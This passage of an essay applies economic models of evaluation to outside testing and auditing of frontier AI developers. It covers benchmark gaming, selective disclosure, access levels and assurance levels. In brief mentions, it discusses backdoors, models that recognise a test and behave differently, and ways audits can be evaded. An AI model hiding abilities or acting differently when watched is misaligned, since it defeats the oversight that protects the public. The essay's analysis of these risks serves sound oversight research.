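Governments face a similar temptation before elections, and some countries have set up fiscal councils to monitor them. These public bodies assess a government's budget but don't control taxes or spending. Close to 40 existed at the end of 2015, about three times as many as ten years earlier. *The political economy of fiscal transparency and independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof, 2017) models how such a council affects a government that wants to look competent.

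In their model, voters see the quality of public services, which depends on the government's competence, luck with the economy, and how much the government borrows. The government borrows too much so that services improve before the vote. Voters expect this and allow for it, so in equilibrium the extra borrowing does not mislead them. The government still does it because it would otherwise look less competent than it is.

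A council's effect depends on what it measures. Suppose that competence and luck vary equally, and that voters raise their estimate of competence by half a point when services improve by one point. If the council publishes a measure of competence with an error variance half that of competence, voters rely less on services, and the same improvement raises their estimate by only a quarter of a point. Borrowing then does less to make the government popular, so the government borrows less.

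If the council instead publishes an equally accurate measure of the state of the economy, voters can discount most of the effect of luck on the services they see. Services become a better guide to the government's competence, voters respond by three-quarters of a point, and the government has more reason to borrow. A signal about the borrowing changes nothing, because voters have already worked out how much a government in that position will borrow.

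A developer's score on a public safety benchmark likewise depends on how safe the system is, on luck, and on preparation for that benchmark. An evaluator that measures safety with fresh tests of its own gives buyers better evidence to rely on, so developers gain less from preparing for the benchmark. An evaluator that repeats the benchmark many times to average out the luck may increase that gain, because buyers will then trust the benchmark more. The parallel is loose, but it suggests that an evaluator should prioritize its own tests over refining the developer's.

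These results are clearest when voters care mostly about competence. If a government is far ahead or behind for other reasons, such as ideology, Beetsma and colleagues find that better information about its competence can increase borrowing. Buyers of AI systems also consider other things, such as price and capability. Studies associate real fiscal councils with more accurate budget forecasts and better compliance with budget rules, but the studies are few and the evidence is tentative.

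### Whether a tough evaluator gets more effort

All of this assumes an unbiased evaluator. Anyone who relies on a biased report will make mistakes, but Stepanov (2015), in *Biased Performance Evaluation in a Model of Career Concerns*, found that some bias usually helps because it makes the party under evaluation work harder.

In the model, an agent does some work and an evaluator sees how well it went. A principal, who does not see this, listens to the evaluator and then decides whether to keep the agent. The agent makes an effort only because it wants to be kept. Economists call this a "career concerns" model.

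Performance is the sum of ability and effort. Nobody, including the agent, knows the agent's ability, so the evaluator estimates it by subtracting the effort she expects from the performance she sees. An agent that works as hard as she expects gains no undeserved credit, but one that works less hard looks less able than it is.

In a hypothetical example, the principal is a hospital group and the agent is an AI developer whose system the hospitals use. The hospitals must decide whether to renew the developer's contract. Developers' ability to build safe systems follows a bell curve with an average of 100 points and a standard deviation of 10. The hospitals could switch to a supplier worth 85 points, so they want to keep any developer with an ability of 85 or more. An unbiased evaluator would advise renewal at 85 points, while a tough one might advise it only at 90.

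Effort matters only to a developer that might end up close to the bar. Few developers have an ability near 85, and nearly all the others would pass without trying. More of them are near 90, so there is a better chance that a little extra effort will decide the matter. Effort is greatest when the bar is at the most common ability, here 100, and falls again above it, as more and more developers have no hope of passing. In symbols, the agent chooses effort *e* so that

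δ*B* × *f*(bar) = *c*′(*e*)

where *B* is the value of being kept, δ is a discount because that value comes later, *f*(bar) is the height of the ability curve at the bar, and *c*′(*e*) is the cost of one more unit of effort.

If δ*B* is 100 and the cost of one more unit of effort equals the effort already made, the developer makes 1.3 points of effort under the unbiased evaluator and 2.4 under the tough one. The hospitals gain 1.1 points of effort from the tough evaluator, but they lose about a quarter of a point on average because they sometimes drop a developer with an ability between 85 and 90 that they should have kept. If they weight this year's performance and next year's equally, the tough evaluator is better for them.

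An evaluator without authority can set the bar only so high. The best bar for the hospitals in this example would be 92.5, but developers that fell short of it would have an average ability of nearly 87, which is better than the alternative supplier's. The hospitals would therefore ignore an unfavourable report, and the developer, knowing this, would make no effort. A regulator with the power to end the contract could apply the higher bar, provided that the hospitals could not overrule it afterwards. Stepanov finds more generally that handing the decision to an evaluator can be better than listening to its advice when only a very biased evaluator would motivate the agent to work.

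The evaluator should generally be biased towards toughness when the agent is hard to replace and towards leniency when the agent is easy to replace. For example, if the hospitals had an excellent alternative worth 115 points, they would renew only with an exceptional developer, and most developers would give up. A lenient evaluator would restore some of their effort. The bias should be larger when the agent has more to gain from being kept. It should be smaller when people are very unsure of the agent's ability, at least if abilities follow a bell curve and the cost of effort rises as it does here.

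### Whether the result applies to AI developers

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and customers that have built their businesses around one of these systems may tolerate many faults. By Stepanov's reasoning, the developer should face an evaluator stricter than its customers, but several of his assumptions do not fit this case.

Bias is useful in the model because the principal cannot commit to a strict bar. The hospitals would like to threaten to drop any developer below 90, but when the time came they would keep one at 87. A tough evaluator makes the threat believable by telling them only that the developer failed. If they could write the bar into a contract and hold to it, an unbiased evaluator would do just as well. AI customers can put safety requirements in their contracts, and a law could set a minimum standard, so there may be less need for bias. (Stepanov also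 tried letting the principal pay a bonus to an agent it keeps. Some bias generally remained useful, because bonuses cost money.)

The model also assumes that the agent knows no more than anyone else about its own ability. An AI developer usually has a fair idea of how safe its system is well before an outsider sees it. If it already knows that it will pass easily, or that it will fail whatever it does, a small change in the passing standard will not make it work harder. Stepanov's model also assumes that the evaluator sees the agent's performance exactly, which an outsider with four days to test an AI model can hardly do.

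Stepanov also assumes that there is only one evaluator. Once the developer has done its work, the hospitals would rather have an unbiased opinion, and if they could easily get one, they would ignore the tough evaluator. Developers would expect this and stop making the extra effort. Stepanov thinks it realistic that a second opinion is hard or costly to get. But several organisations test the leading AI models, and some publish their results, so customers can compare them.

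Finally, the agent makes only one kind of effort, whereas a developer has to divide its care among many dangers. In *Biased Supervision* (Delfgaauw and Souverijn, 2016), a supervisor who prefers certain tasks can steer employees towards them and away from work that matters more to the organisation. An evaluator that was strict about biological weapons and lenient about cyberattacks might get a developer to work very hard on the first even if the second mattered more.

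These differences make deliberate bias a poor tool for AI evaluation. The most applicable part of Stepanov's argument is about how hard the tests should be to pass. An unbiased evaluator can still choose tests that nearly every developer passes, and such tests will not make developers more careful.

### A government that chooses its own adviser

In Stepanov's model, the principal wants someone else to put in effort. Commissioned evaluation is often closer to a situation in which the decision-maker also chooses its adviser. Patacconi and Vikander (2014) study this situation in *A model of public opinion management*, using a government that is keener on a policy, such as building a nuclear power plant, than the public is. An agency reports on whether the plan is a good one, the government decides, and the public may protest.

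An independent agency reports what it finds, but a government that controls a politicised agency can staff it with people who favour its position, so that the agency reports some unfavourable findings as favourable. Both the government and the public then see only the slanted report. *On the (Mis-)Use of Information for Public Debate* (Patacconi and Vikander, 2013) gives the example of "Curve Ball", an informant whose invented stories about mobile biological weapons in Iraq became central to American intelligence before the 2003 war. Officials appear to have suppressed doubts about him.

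The public should usually want an independent agency, but the model contains an exception. Suppose half of all plans are good. The agency makes two findings about each plan, and each finding is right 80% of the time. The public wants a plan to go ahead if it is at least 60% likely to be good. The government would accept a 35% chance, but it dislikes protests, so it will defy the public only if the chance is at least 49%.

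If an independent agency makes one favourable and one unfavourable finding, the plan is 50% likely to be good, and the government goes ahead despite the protests. If the government chooses the agency's staff instead, the slant that suits it best turns 24% of unfavourable findings into favourable ones. Everybody knows that only favourable findings can be false, so a mixed report now means that the plan is 35% likely to be good, and the government drops it.

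| | Bad plans that go ahead | Good plans that the government drops |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | 36% | 4% |
| Politicised agency | 16% | 28% |

The government in this example has made itself more cautious by slanting its own information. The public is better off with the politicised agency because people mind a bad plan one and a half times as much as losing a good one.

The exception is narrow, because with these numbers the politicised agency helps only when the threat of protest puts the government's bar between about 48% and 50%. If the threat were stronger, the government would drop plans with mixed reports even if the agency were independent. Only 4% of bad plans would then go ahead, and slanted findings would just do damage. If the threat were a little weaker, the government would prefer honest information and go ahead on mixed reports. The exception covers more cases when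 protesting is burdensome for the public. Patacconi and Vikander conclude that independence is clearly better where public pressure on the government is strong.

They also find that a secret report is never the best choice for the public. Secrecy removes the reason to slant a report, since nobody outside will read it. But the public then cannot tell whether the government acted on strong or weak evidence, and so cannot save its protests for the cases that deserve them. An independent agency that publishes its reports avoids the slant without this drawback.

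An AI company that wants to release a system and picks its own evaluator resembles the government in the model in some ways, since it is keener on the release than the public is and would like a favourable report to show to customers. But the government becomes cautious only because it has no other information, whereas an AI company runs its own tests. If the company hires a lenient evaluator, it can show the flattering report to the public and use its own results to decide what to do. The slant then misleads others without making the company more careful.

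The model fits better where the company has to rely on outsiders. A developer with no biologists may not know whether its AI system could help someone make a pathogen, and a report from lenient specialists would leave it as uncertain as everyone else. Even then, the public would gain from the leniency only if the company understood how uninformative the report was and acted more cautiously as a result.

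## Why an unbiased evaluator can still be misled

An honest evaluator whose measurements are correct on average can still reach the wrong conclusion about a developer. A developer knows its own expectations about harm, which complicated the taxes in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. It may also know which customers are unlikely to have problems and which dangers the evaluator will not test for. If it can use this knowledge to get a good report, it has less reason to build a safer system.

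### Choosing the cases

In the 1990s, New York's health department published hospitals' death rates for surgery patients. Hospitals could improve their figures by operating on healthier people, and outcomes for severely ill patients became much worse. Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, use this case to work out what a regulator should measure when those being evaluated choose the cases.

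In one model, a regulator announces a scoring rule, and a hospital then treats whichever patients will give it the highest expected score. The loss is the difference between the benefit patients get and the most the hospital could have given them.

If the score is the average result among treated patients, the loss has no upper limit. The hospital ignores very sick people who would gain a lot from treatment, and it may treat healthy people whom the treatment harms. The regulator can improve the score by subtracting an estimate of how each patient would have fared without treatment. The hospital then has no reason to treat people it would harm, but it still treats only the few who gain most, because anyone else would lower its average. If the regulator adds up the gains instead of averaging them, the loss disappears, as long as the regulator knows everything about the patients that the hospital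 knows.

Suppose 100 patients look identical in a regulator's records, but surgeons can tell that 50 are robust and 50 are frail. The regulator estimates that 70% would survive without surgery, which is right for the group as a whole.

| | Survival without surgery | Survival with surgery | True effect of surgery | Effect according to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust patients | 90% | 80% | −10 points | +10 points |
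| Frail patients | 50% | 65% | +15 points | −5 points |

The hospital scores highest when it operates only on the robust patients. It is then scored as having saved 5 lives per 100 patients, when its operations caused 5 additional deaths. Operating on the frail patients instead would have saved 7.5 lives, so the loss is 12.5 lives per 100 patients.

Theorem 3 in the paper puts a limit on this loss. Let *X* be what both sides know about a patient, *U* what only the hospital knows, and μ₀ the expected outcome without treatment. Let γ be the average size of the gap between μ₀(*X*), which the regulator estimates, and μ₀(*X*, *U*), which the hospital knows. The theorem states that

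loss per patient ≤ 2γ

The limit is 2γ because the score can overrate the hospital's choice of patients by up to γ and underrate the best choice by up to γ. In the example, the regulator's estimate is off by 20 points for every patient, so the limit is 40 lives per 100, well above the actual loss. Wang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to γ, so the limit cannot be lowered by more than half.

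The theorem assumes that the hospital cares only about its expected score and that treating one patient does not affect another. The regulator must see the result for every treated patient. Its estimates must come from outside data and be right on average for each group of patients it can tell apart. If it instead bases them on the patients the hospital chose not to treat, the hospital can influence the estimates as well as the results. A similar limit then holds only under a stronger assumption about how much the hidden information can matter.

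An AI developer can choose cases in the same way when it picks customers for a beta test. It may know which customers have good security staff, while the evaluator knows only their size and industry. If it picks those customers, the evaluator could count every incident correctly and still conclude that the system is safer than it is. By the logic of the theorem, the danger depends on how well the developer's private knowledge predicts incidents rather than on how much it knows.

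Giving an evaluator more information can make its decisions worse if the information is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested this with data on 7,264 patients from a trial of stroke treatments, in which some received a high dose of heparin, a blood thinner, as well as aspirin. They used a statistical model to estimate how each patient would do with and without heparin. A regulator that knew nothing about the patients caused a loss of 0.074 on an outcome scale running from −4 to 3. When it knew demographic details, the loss rose to 0.089. In both cases, patients would have been better off if nobody had received heparin. The loss fell substantially once the regulator knew the most important features, fewer than half of the 20 in the data. Because the outcomes came from a fitted model, the exercise shows only that partial information can do harm.

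The most direct remedy is to take the choice of cases away from the developer. If the evaluator draws beta customers at random from a full list, the developer cannot use what it knows about them to influence the selection. But the developer may consider the list confidential, and the draw may expose customers who are poorly equipped to deal with a faulty system. The evaluator could instead let the developer choose the customers and require it to disclose everything it knew about them at the time. Someone must then work out which of those facts predict trouble.

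### Effort that moves to the measured risk

A developer can also get a good report by working on whatever the evaluator measures and neglecting the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) describes a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Rewarding the measured tasks makes the worker try harder at them but may draw effort away from the others. The usual example is school teaching, where standardised tests measure memorisation much more accurately than critical thinking, so teachers rewarded for test results have a reason to stop teaching critical thinking.

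Suppose an AI company's safety team has 10 units of effort to divide between preventing misuse of its system for cyberattacks and for biological weapons. The system is only as safe as the weaker of the two protections. Without any evaluation, the team puts 5 units into each, and safety is 5. An evaluator then starts measuring only cyber protection, and customers reward a high score. The team may now put all 10 units into cyber protection. The evaluator would correctly report that cyber protection has doubled, even though overall safety has fallen from 5 to 0.

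Whether the team shifts effort to cyber protection depends on the size of the reward. Let *v* be the value the company places on a unit of safety, and *w* the reward it gets for a unit of cyber protection. If the team starts from an even split and moves one unit of effort to cyber protection, the company gains *w* and loses *v*. The team therefore keeps the even split if *w* is less than *v* and moves all its effort to cyber protection if *w* is greater. So when total effort is fixed, the reward either has no effect or reduces safety.

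It can do some good if the company can hire more people. Suppose *v* is $2 million, and each unit of effort costs more than the one before, rising by $0.1 million each time:

| Reward for a unit of cyber protection | Effort on cyber | Effort on biological weapons | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $1 million | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| $3 million | 30 | 0 | 0 |

A small reward makes safety work more profitable, and the company still wants to keep its cyber and biological protections in balance. When the reward is $3 million, cyber work alone pays better than balanced work, and the company puts three times as much effort as before into a system with no protection against biological misuse.

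*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* argues that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. An evaluator of AI systems might likewise do more harm than good by publishing a score for a single risk, if a lot of business depended on that score.

Effort is only part of the problem. Silva (2020) points out in *Self-evaluations* that a school that relies mainly on test results will tend to replace teachers who refuse to teach to the test with teachers who are willing to. Similarly, a developer that kept its protections balanced could lose customers to a rival with a higher cyber score.

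An evaluator that can measure both risks should do so. If it can run only one test, it can choose the risk at random after the developer has finished its work. Suppose a system passes if it has at least 5 units of protection against the tested risk. A developer that split its effort evenly always passes, while one that put everything into cyber protection passes half the time.

Testing one of two subjects at random saves less than it seems to, because the evaluator must still keep specialists in both available. It also learns nothing that time about the subject it didn't pick. With ten risks on the list and one test, a developer that neglected a single risk would go undetected nine times out of ten, so the penalty for failing would have to be much larger. Random selection also misses any risk that isn't on the list, and developers who know the list may move effort away from everything else.

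Hidden tests, like fresh ones, make it harder for a developer to prepare for particular questions. But a developer that knows the questions will all be about cyberattacks still has the same reason to neglect biological weapons. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions, and the evaluator must write new questions whenever the old ones leak. Secrecy does not help much if the model can recognise a test and behave differently.

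An evaluator can also be misled if the developer knows when the evaluation will happen. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) describes how American investment funds had to disclose their holdings every six months. Managers could rearrange the holdings just before the disclosure date and change them back afterwards, a practice known as window dressing. An AI developer could similarly prepare for an evaluation, for example by assigning more staff to watch for misuse that week. Unannounced checks would prevent this, but they require permanent access to the company's systems.

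### Judging a decision by its outcome

An evaluator who tries to avoid these problems by ignoring test scores and looking at what happened after release can still be misled, because a good result may be luck and even a sound decision may turn out badly.

Suppose half of all companies are careful and have a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. After a year without an accident, the chance that a company is careful rises only from 50% to 52%. It would take 26 accident-free years in a row to reach 90%, and by then the company would have replaced its systems many times. An accident is better evidence, but one in six companies that had an accident would still be careful.

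It therefore seems sensible to look at the company's decisions as well. A general result in economics, which Prat attributes to Holmström, supports this. When the problem is that someone may not be working hard enough, and the employer can base pay on whatever it sees, more information about that person never hurts the employer. An outside evaluator that checks whether a company ran the tests it promised is in roughly the employer's position.

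Prat shows that the answer can change when the decision calls for expert judgement and the expert wants to look clever. In an AI version of his example, a model sometimes deletes users' files. The cause is equally likely to be sabotage by an attacker or an accident in the training data. The company's safety team must decide which, and the repair works only if the team is right. Half of all teams are skilled, but no team knows whether it is. A skilled team always recognises sabotage but can only guess when the cause is an accident. An unskilled team guesses in both cases.

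If outsiders see only whether the repair worked, a success makes the team look more skilled, so the team follows its best judgement, which is right five times out of eight.

Now suppose outsiders can also read the team's diagnosis. If they believed that every team reported its honest judgement, they would put the chance that the team is skilled at:

| | The cause was sabotage | The cause was an accident |
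|---|---|---|
| The team diagnosed sabotage | 67% | 50% |
| The team diagnosed an accident | 0% | 50% |

Diagnosing sabotage never makes a team look worse than diagnosing an accident, and sometimes makes it look much better. A team that suspects an accident will therefore say "sabotage" anyway. Prat finds that in the best remaining outcome, every team gives the same diagnosis whatever its evidence. Each team is then right only half the time, and outsiders learn nothing about its skill.

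This happens because only one of the diagnoses is a mark of skill. If skill helped teams recognise accidents and sabotage equally, neither diagnosis would make a team look more skilled, and outsiders could read both without doing harm. The model also assumes that nobody can tie the team's pay to results in advance. Prat reports that experts who know something about their own ability have less reason to conform, but that the main results still hold.

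*Costly transparency* (2012) reaches the related conclusion that when everyone already has a strong opinion on the facts, it is never best to observe both an expert's action and its consequences. For instance, if almost everybody at an AI company expected a new model to be safe, an employee who noticed a warning sign might be reluctant to write it down where outsiders could read it.

Hindsight bias can also mislead evaluators. People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know that it happened. *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government* reports survey evidence from the United States during the first wave of Covid-19. The average respondent wrongly remembered having supported much stricter restrictions at the start of the wave. Respondents were randomly assigned to versions of the survey that produced different levels of bias, and the results showed that the bias reduced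 trust in government. An evaluator who looks back after an AI accident could judge the developer unfairly in the same way.

Hindsight bias can also do some good. In *Hindsight-biased evaluation of political decision makers*, Schuett and Wagner model politicians who sometimes go against what the public knows and gamble on a policy that will probably do harm, in order to look better informed. If the policy succeeds, the politician impresses voters who remember how unlikely that was. Voters with hindsight bias don't remember, so the gamble does less for the politician's reputation. Schuett and Wagner find that the bias can therefore reduce these gambles and leave society better off. The model identifies a real danger in giving developers credit for bold releases that happened to turn out well, though it would be strange to choose evaluators because they have hindsight bias.

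The case for looking at an AI company's decisions is strongest where people can agree beforehand on what the company should do, such as run a particular test or repair a flaw before release. It is weaker for difficult judgements where one answer sounds more expert. An evaluator can reduce hindsight bias by requiring the company to record its evidence and its estimate of the risk before release. But staff who expect outsiders to read their notes may write down the conventional view, or write less. Governments have the same worry. Prat notes that more than thirty countries had laws giving citizens access to public documents, but these laws often exempted material prepared before a decision. An evaluator could compromise by asking for the test results and the final estimate, but not for a record of who argued for what.

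### When a developer will share what it knows

An evaluator can require evidence only if it knows the evidence exists. A developer may have found a measurement that predicts accidents very well and that no outsider has thought of. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ask when the party under evaluation will volunteer such a measurement.

In one model, a developer will reveal measurements that identify its hardest tasks and conceal those that identify its easiest. Suppose a government pays a developer to repair flaws, and each repair is worth $100,000 to the government. A repair costs the developer $20,000, $30,000, $70,000 or $80,000, all equally often. The government can't tell the flaws apart, so it offers one price, and its best choice is $30,000. Out of every four flaws, the developer repairs the two cheapest and makes a profit of $10,000.

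The developer would gladly reveal a measurement that identifies the two expensive repairs. The government would then pay $80,000 for each of those and $30,000 for each of the others. The developer would repair all four flaws and double its profit to $20,000, and the government would gain too. But if a measurement identified the cheapest repair, the government would pay only $20,000 for it, and the developer would make no profit.

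Wang, Jordan and colleagues found the same pattern in Uber and Lyft ride prices in Boston. In their simulation, a driver deciding whether to switch to a new company would want that company to know which trips were very long, but not which were very short.

An evaluator that only publishes results does not pay for repairs, so the model applies to it loosely. Still, a developer has a similar reason to volunteer facts that excuse a bad result and keep quiet about facts that make it look worse. It might tell an evaluator that criminals attack its AI system far more often than a rival's, but be less keen to mention that it could have stopped most of the attacks with a cheap filter. The model also assumes that once the developer has revealed a measurement, it cannot lie about the values, which is realistic only if the evaluator can check the company's data.

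Wang, Jordan and colleagues find that a developer that would rather conceal a measurement than fully reveal it will sometimes prefer to share a noisy version, reporting the true value with a certain probability and a random value otherwise. Both sides gain in these cases. However, the noisy measurement is useful across many cases but unreliable for any single one, which is a serious drawback if the evaluator is looking for one dangerous flaw.

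Silva considers another way to use private knowledge, letting people choose how an evaluator will judge them. In a hypothetical university, a lecturer deserves to stay if they are good at research or teaching. The university has a test for each skill, which 90% of people with the skill pass, along with 30% of people without it. If the university keeps anybody who passes at least one test, it keeps 93% of lecturers who are good at exactly one thing, but also 51% of those who are good at neither. If every lecturer must choose one test in advance, those figures fall to 90% and 30%, while the share of lecturers good at both who stay falls from 99% to 90%.

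The choice of test is useful because there are several ways to be a good lecturer, and each kind of good lecturer wants a different test. Silva finds that the choice is pointless when a job requires only one skill and better workers tend to get better results, because every good worker then wants the same test. It would also be pointless in the example of the 10 units of effort if a system is only as safe as its weaker protection. A good developer would then have to be strong on both cyber and biology, so letting developers choose between the two tests would help only those with a weakness to hide.

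Silva also discusses an author who knows which of two referees understands a paper's subject. The journal can let the author choose between them if even an author with a weak paper has at least as good a chance of acceptance with the referee who understands it. This condition probably fails in AI evaluation, since a developer whose system has a dangerous flaw probably has a better chance of passing with an evaluator who cannot recognise the flaw.

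Since voluntary sharing is selective, an evaluator may need a right to demand internal evidence. Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that these concerns can also hide self-serving behaviour. They suggest that a decision-maker whose errors fall mostly on one side should have to disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. For example, an evaluator might find that a developer's internal tests missed many real flaws but almost never raised a false alarm, and ask to see how the developer chose its tests.

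Developers can disclose information without publishing it. Cofone and Strandburg also discuss releasing information in stages, in part, through an intermediary, or only to certain audiences. A developer could show an evaluator its internal test records without showing them to its rivals, though customers would then have to trust the evaluator's account. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a duty to hand over results can discourage testing, so the evaluator would also need to require some of the tests.

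## What outside evaluators can see

Most outside evaluators see about as much of an AI system as a paying customer does. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field at the end of 2025 and found that only a few evaluators had early or privileged access. Even they mostly had black-box access, meaning they could send inputs to a model and read its outputs but not look inside it.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has. A lot of one doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with black-box access would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off), even if the developer shared all the model's training data.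 An evaluator with only a week could not make much use of thousands of pages of internal test records.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Black-box access to several versions, including one without safety training; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities behind each output; the filters' responses | Full view and control of the model's internal calculations; direct tests of the filters |
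| Documents | Topics in the training data; instructions the deployed model receives; brief statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings of the deployed model | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

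At Level 1, evaluators can use the version without safety training to determine whether the public version lacks an ability or declines to use it. The model's written reasoning also helps with this. But the developer may give evaluators only an assurance about its own test results. For instance, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could not verify this from the statement alone.

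Charnock and colleagues expect Level 1 to uncover mainly obvious problems, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model gives a working recipe for a poison once in every 10,000 requests, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the recipe. If the public then asks a million times, the model gives it out about 100 times.

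Level 2 helps with rare failures. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, before it picks one. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to give it, though this works best when the evaluator already knows what the dangerous answer looks like. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't, so it gives a better idea of the most the model can do.

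Some dangerous behaviour may not show up in the outputs an evaluator collects. At Level 3, the evaluator can look for internal patterns associated with lying, for example, or alter the model's internal state to see how the model behaves. Charnock and colleagues think this would probably give the most accurate results. The evidence comes from models that developers publish for download, because no outside evaluator had yet piloted such access on a closed commercial model.

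Developers have provided parts of Level 2. Some have offered fine-tuning on custom data and shown output probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. But no developer appears to have told evaluators more about its training data than Level 1 requires, or to have given them more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues worked from public documents, so some private arrangements may be more generous. They consider Level 2 clearly feasible for developers.

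### What "appropriate" access means in the EU

Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with EU law. The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not list what that includes. It says only that an appropriate method may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative.

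Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their three levels, which makes Level 1 the minimum. They infer this partly from the Code's rules on monitoring after release, which require developers to give outsiders the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's reasoning. Providing the same versions before release would cost about as much and carry similar security risks, so they conclude that signatories probably should do this.

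A company could dispute this because the rule is about monitoring, not testing before release. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code is open to interpretation, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it. The Code is much clearer about time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is five times as long as SecureBio had with Astra.

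### How much confidence an audit supports

An evaluator with access to one model learns little about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far outsiders can rely on an auditor's conclusion about a company.

| | Duration | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the company's documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
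| AAL-2 | Months | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas it did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, continuously | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

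An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word for what it cannot test. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself, for instance by re-running some of the company's tests and asking staff how they really make decisions. An AAL-3 auditor may examine anything in the company, and an AAL-4 auditor must be able to catch a company spending heavily to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the inspections countries use to enforce arms treaties.

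"Frontier AI Auditing" places the best practice of late 2025 at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) and counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, but says heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

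The levels matter because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the company. For example, an auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is well protected, while its engineers use a more powerful model that can access internal servers. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". A company that picked which system to show the auditor would have the same advantage as the hospitals that picked their patients.

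The two scales are easy to confuse, but their levels don't match exactly. An AAL-1 auditor would see some of the numbers a model uses to calculate its output probabilities, access that Charnock and colleagues reserve for Level 2.

### Short tests and missing models

SecureBio's four days with Astra were not unusual. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and try familiar ways of getting past a model's safeguards, but usually doesn't have time to design new tests, build the software a model needs to carry out long tasks, or repeat a test that failed because of a bug.

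Some evaluators get no access before release. Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model before launching it on 1 September 2026, although similar American organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not reply to ITPro's questions before publication. The institute's director later told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

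Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their next models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. An unnamed senior US official defended the request, saying "they're American companies". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* adds that neither company had responded to its request for confirmation.

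In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he did not name all the models, so it is unclear from his statement whether the institute received the ones in Politico's report. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An evaluator whose funding and methods are fully independent of a developer can still lose access because of a foreign government's decision.

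Evaluators also differ in how much they can do when they work together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise, but no document shows that it ran a model itself. An evaluator that only writes tasks can influence the questions but cannot repeat the test or check a surprising answer.

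### When the released version is different

A longer test does not help much if the developer changes the model before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could happen within a period of 20 business days, leaving the evaluator with results for a model that nobody will use. Freezing the model would solve the problem but delay the developer's improvements, including safety fixes.

Outside evaluators can end up testing a different version of a model from the one the developer releases. The clearest case so far is Llama 4. The version that ranked high on Chatbot Arena was not the one Meta offered for download. Chatbot Arena measures popularity, but the same mismatch could occur in a test of dangerous capabilities.

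A developer can make a product more dangerous without changing the model itself, by adding a tool, loosening a filter, or sending some users' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and found that companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess the risk. At AAL-2, an auditor would check that the public is using the model it tested, for instance by comparing how often the tested and public versions give a certain answer to the same question. The auditor would also put conditions on its conclusions, so that they lapse if the system changes too much.

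### Why a test score is only a minimum

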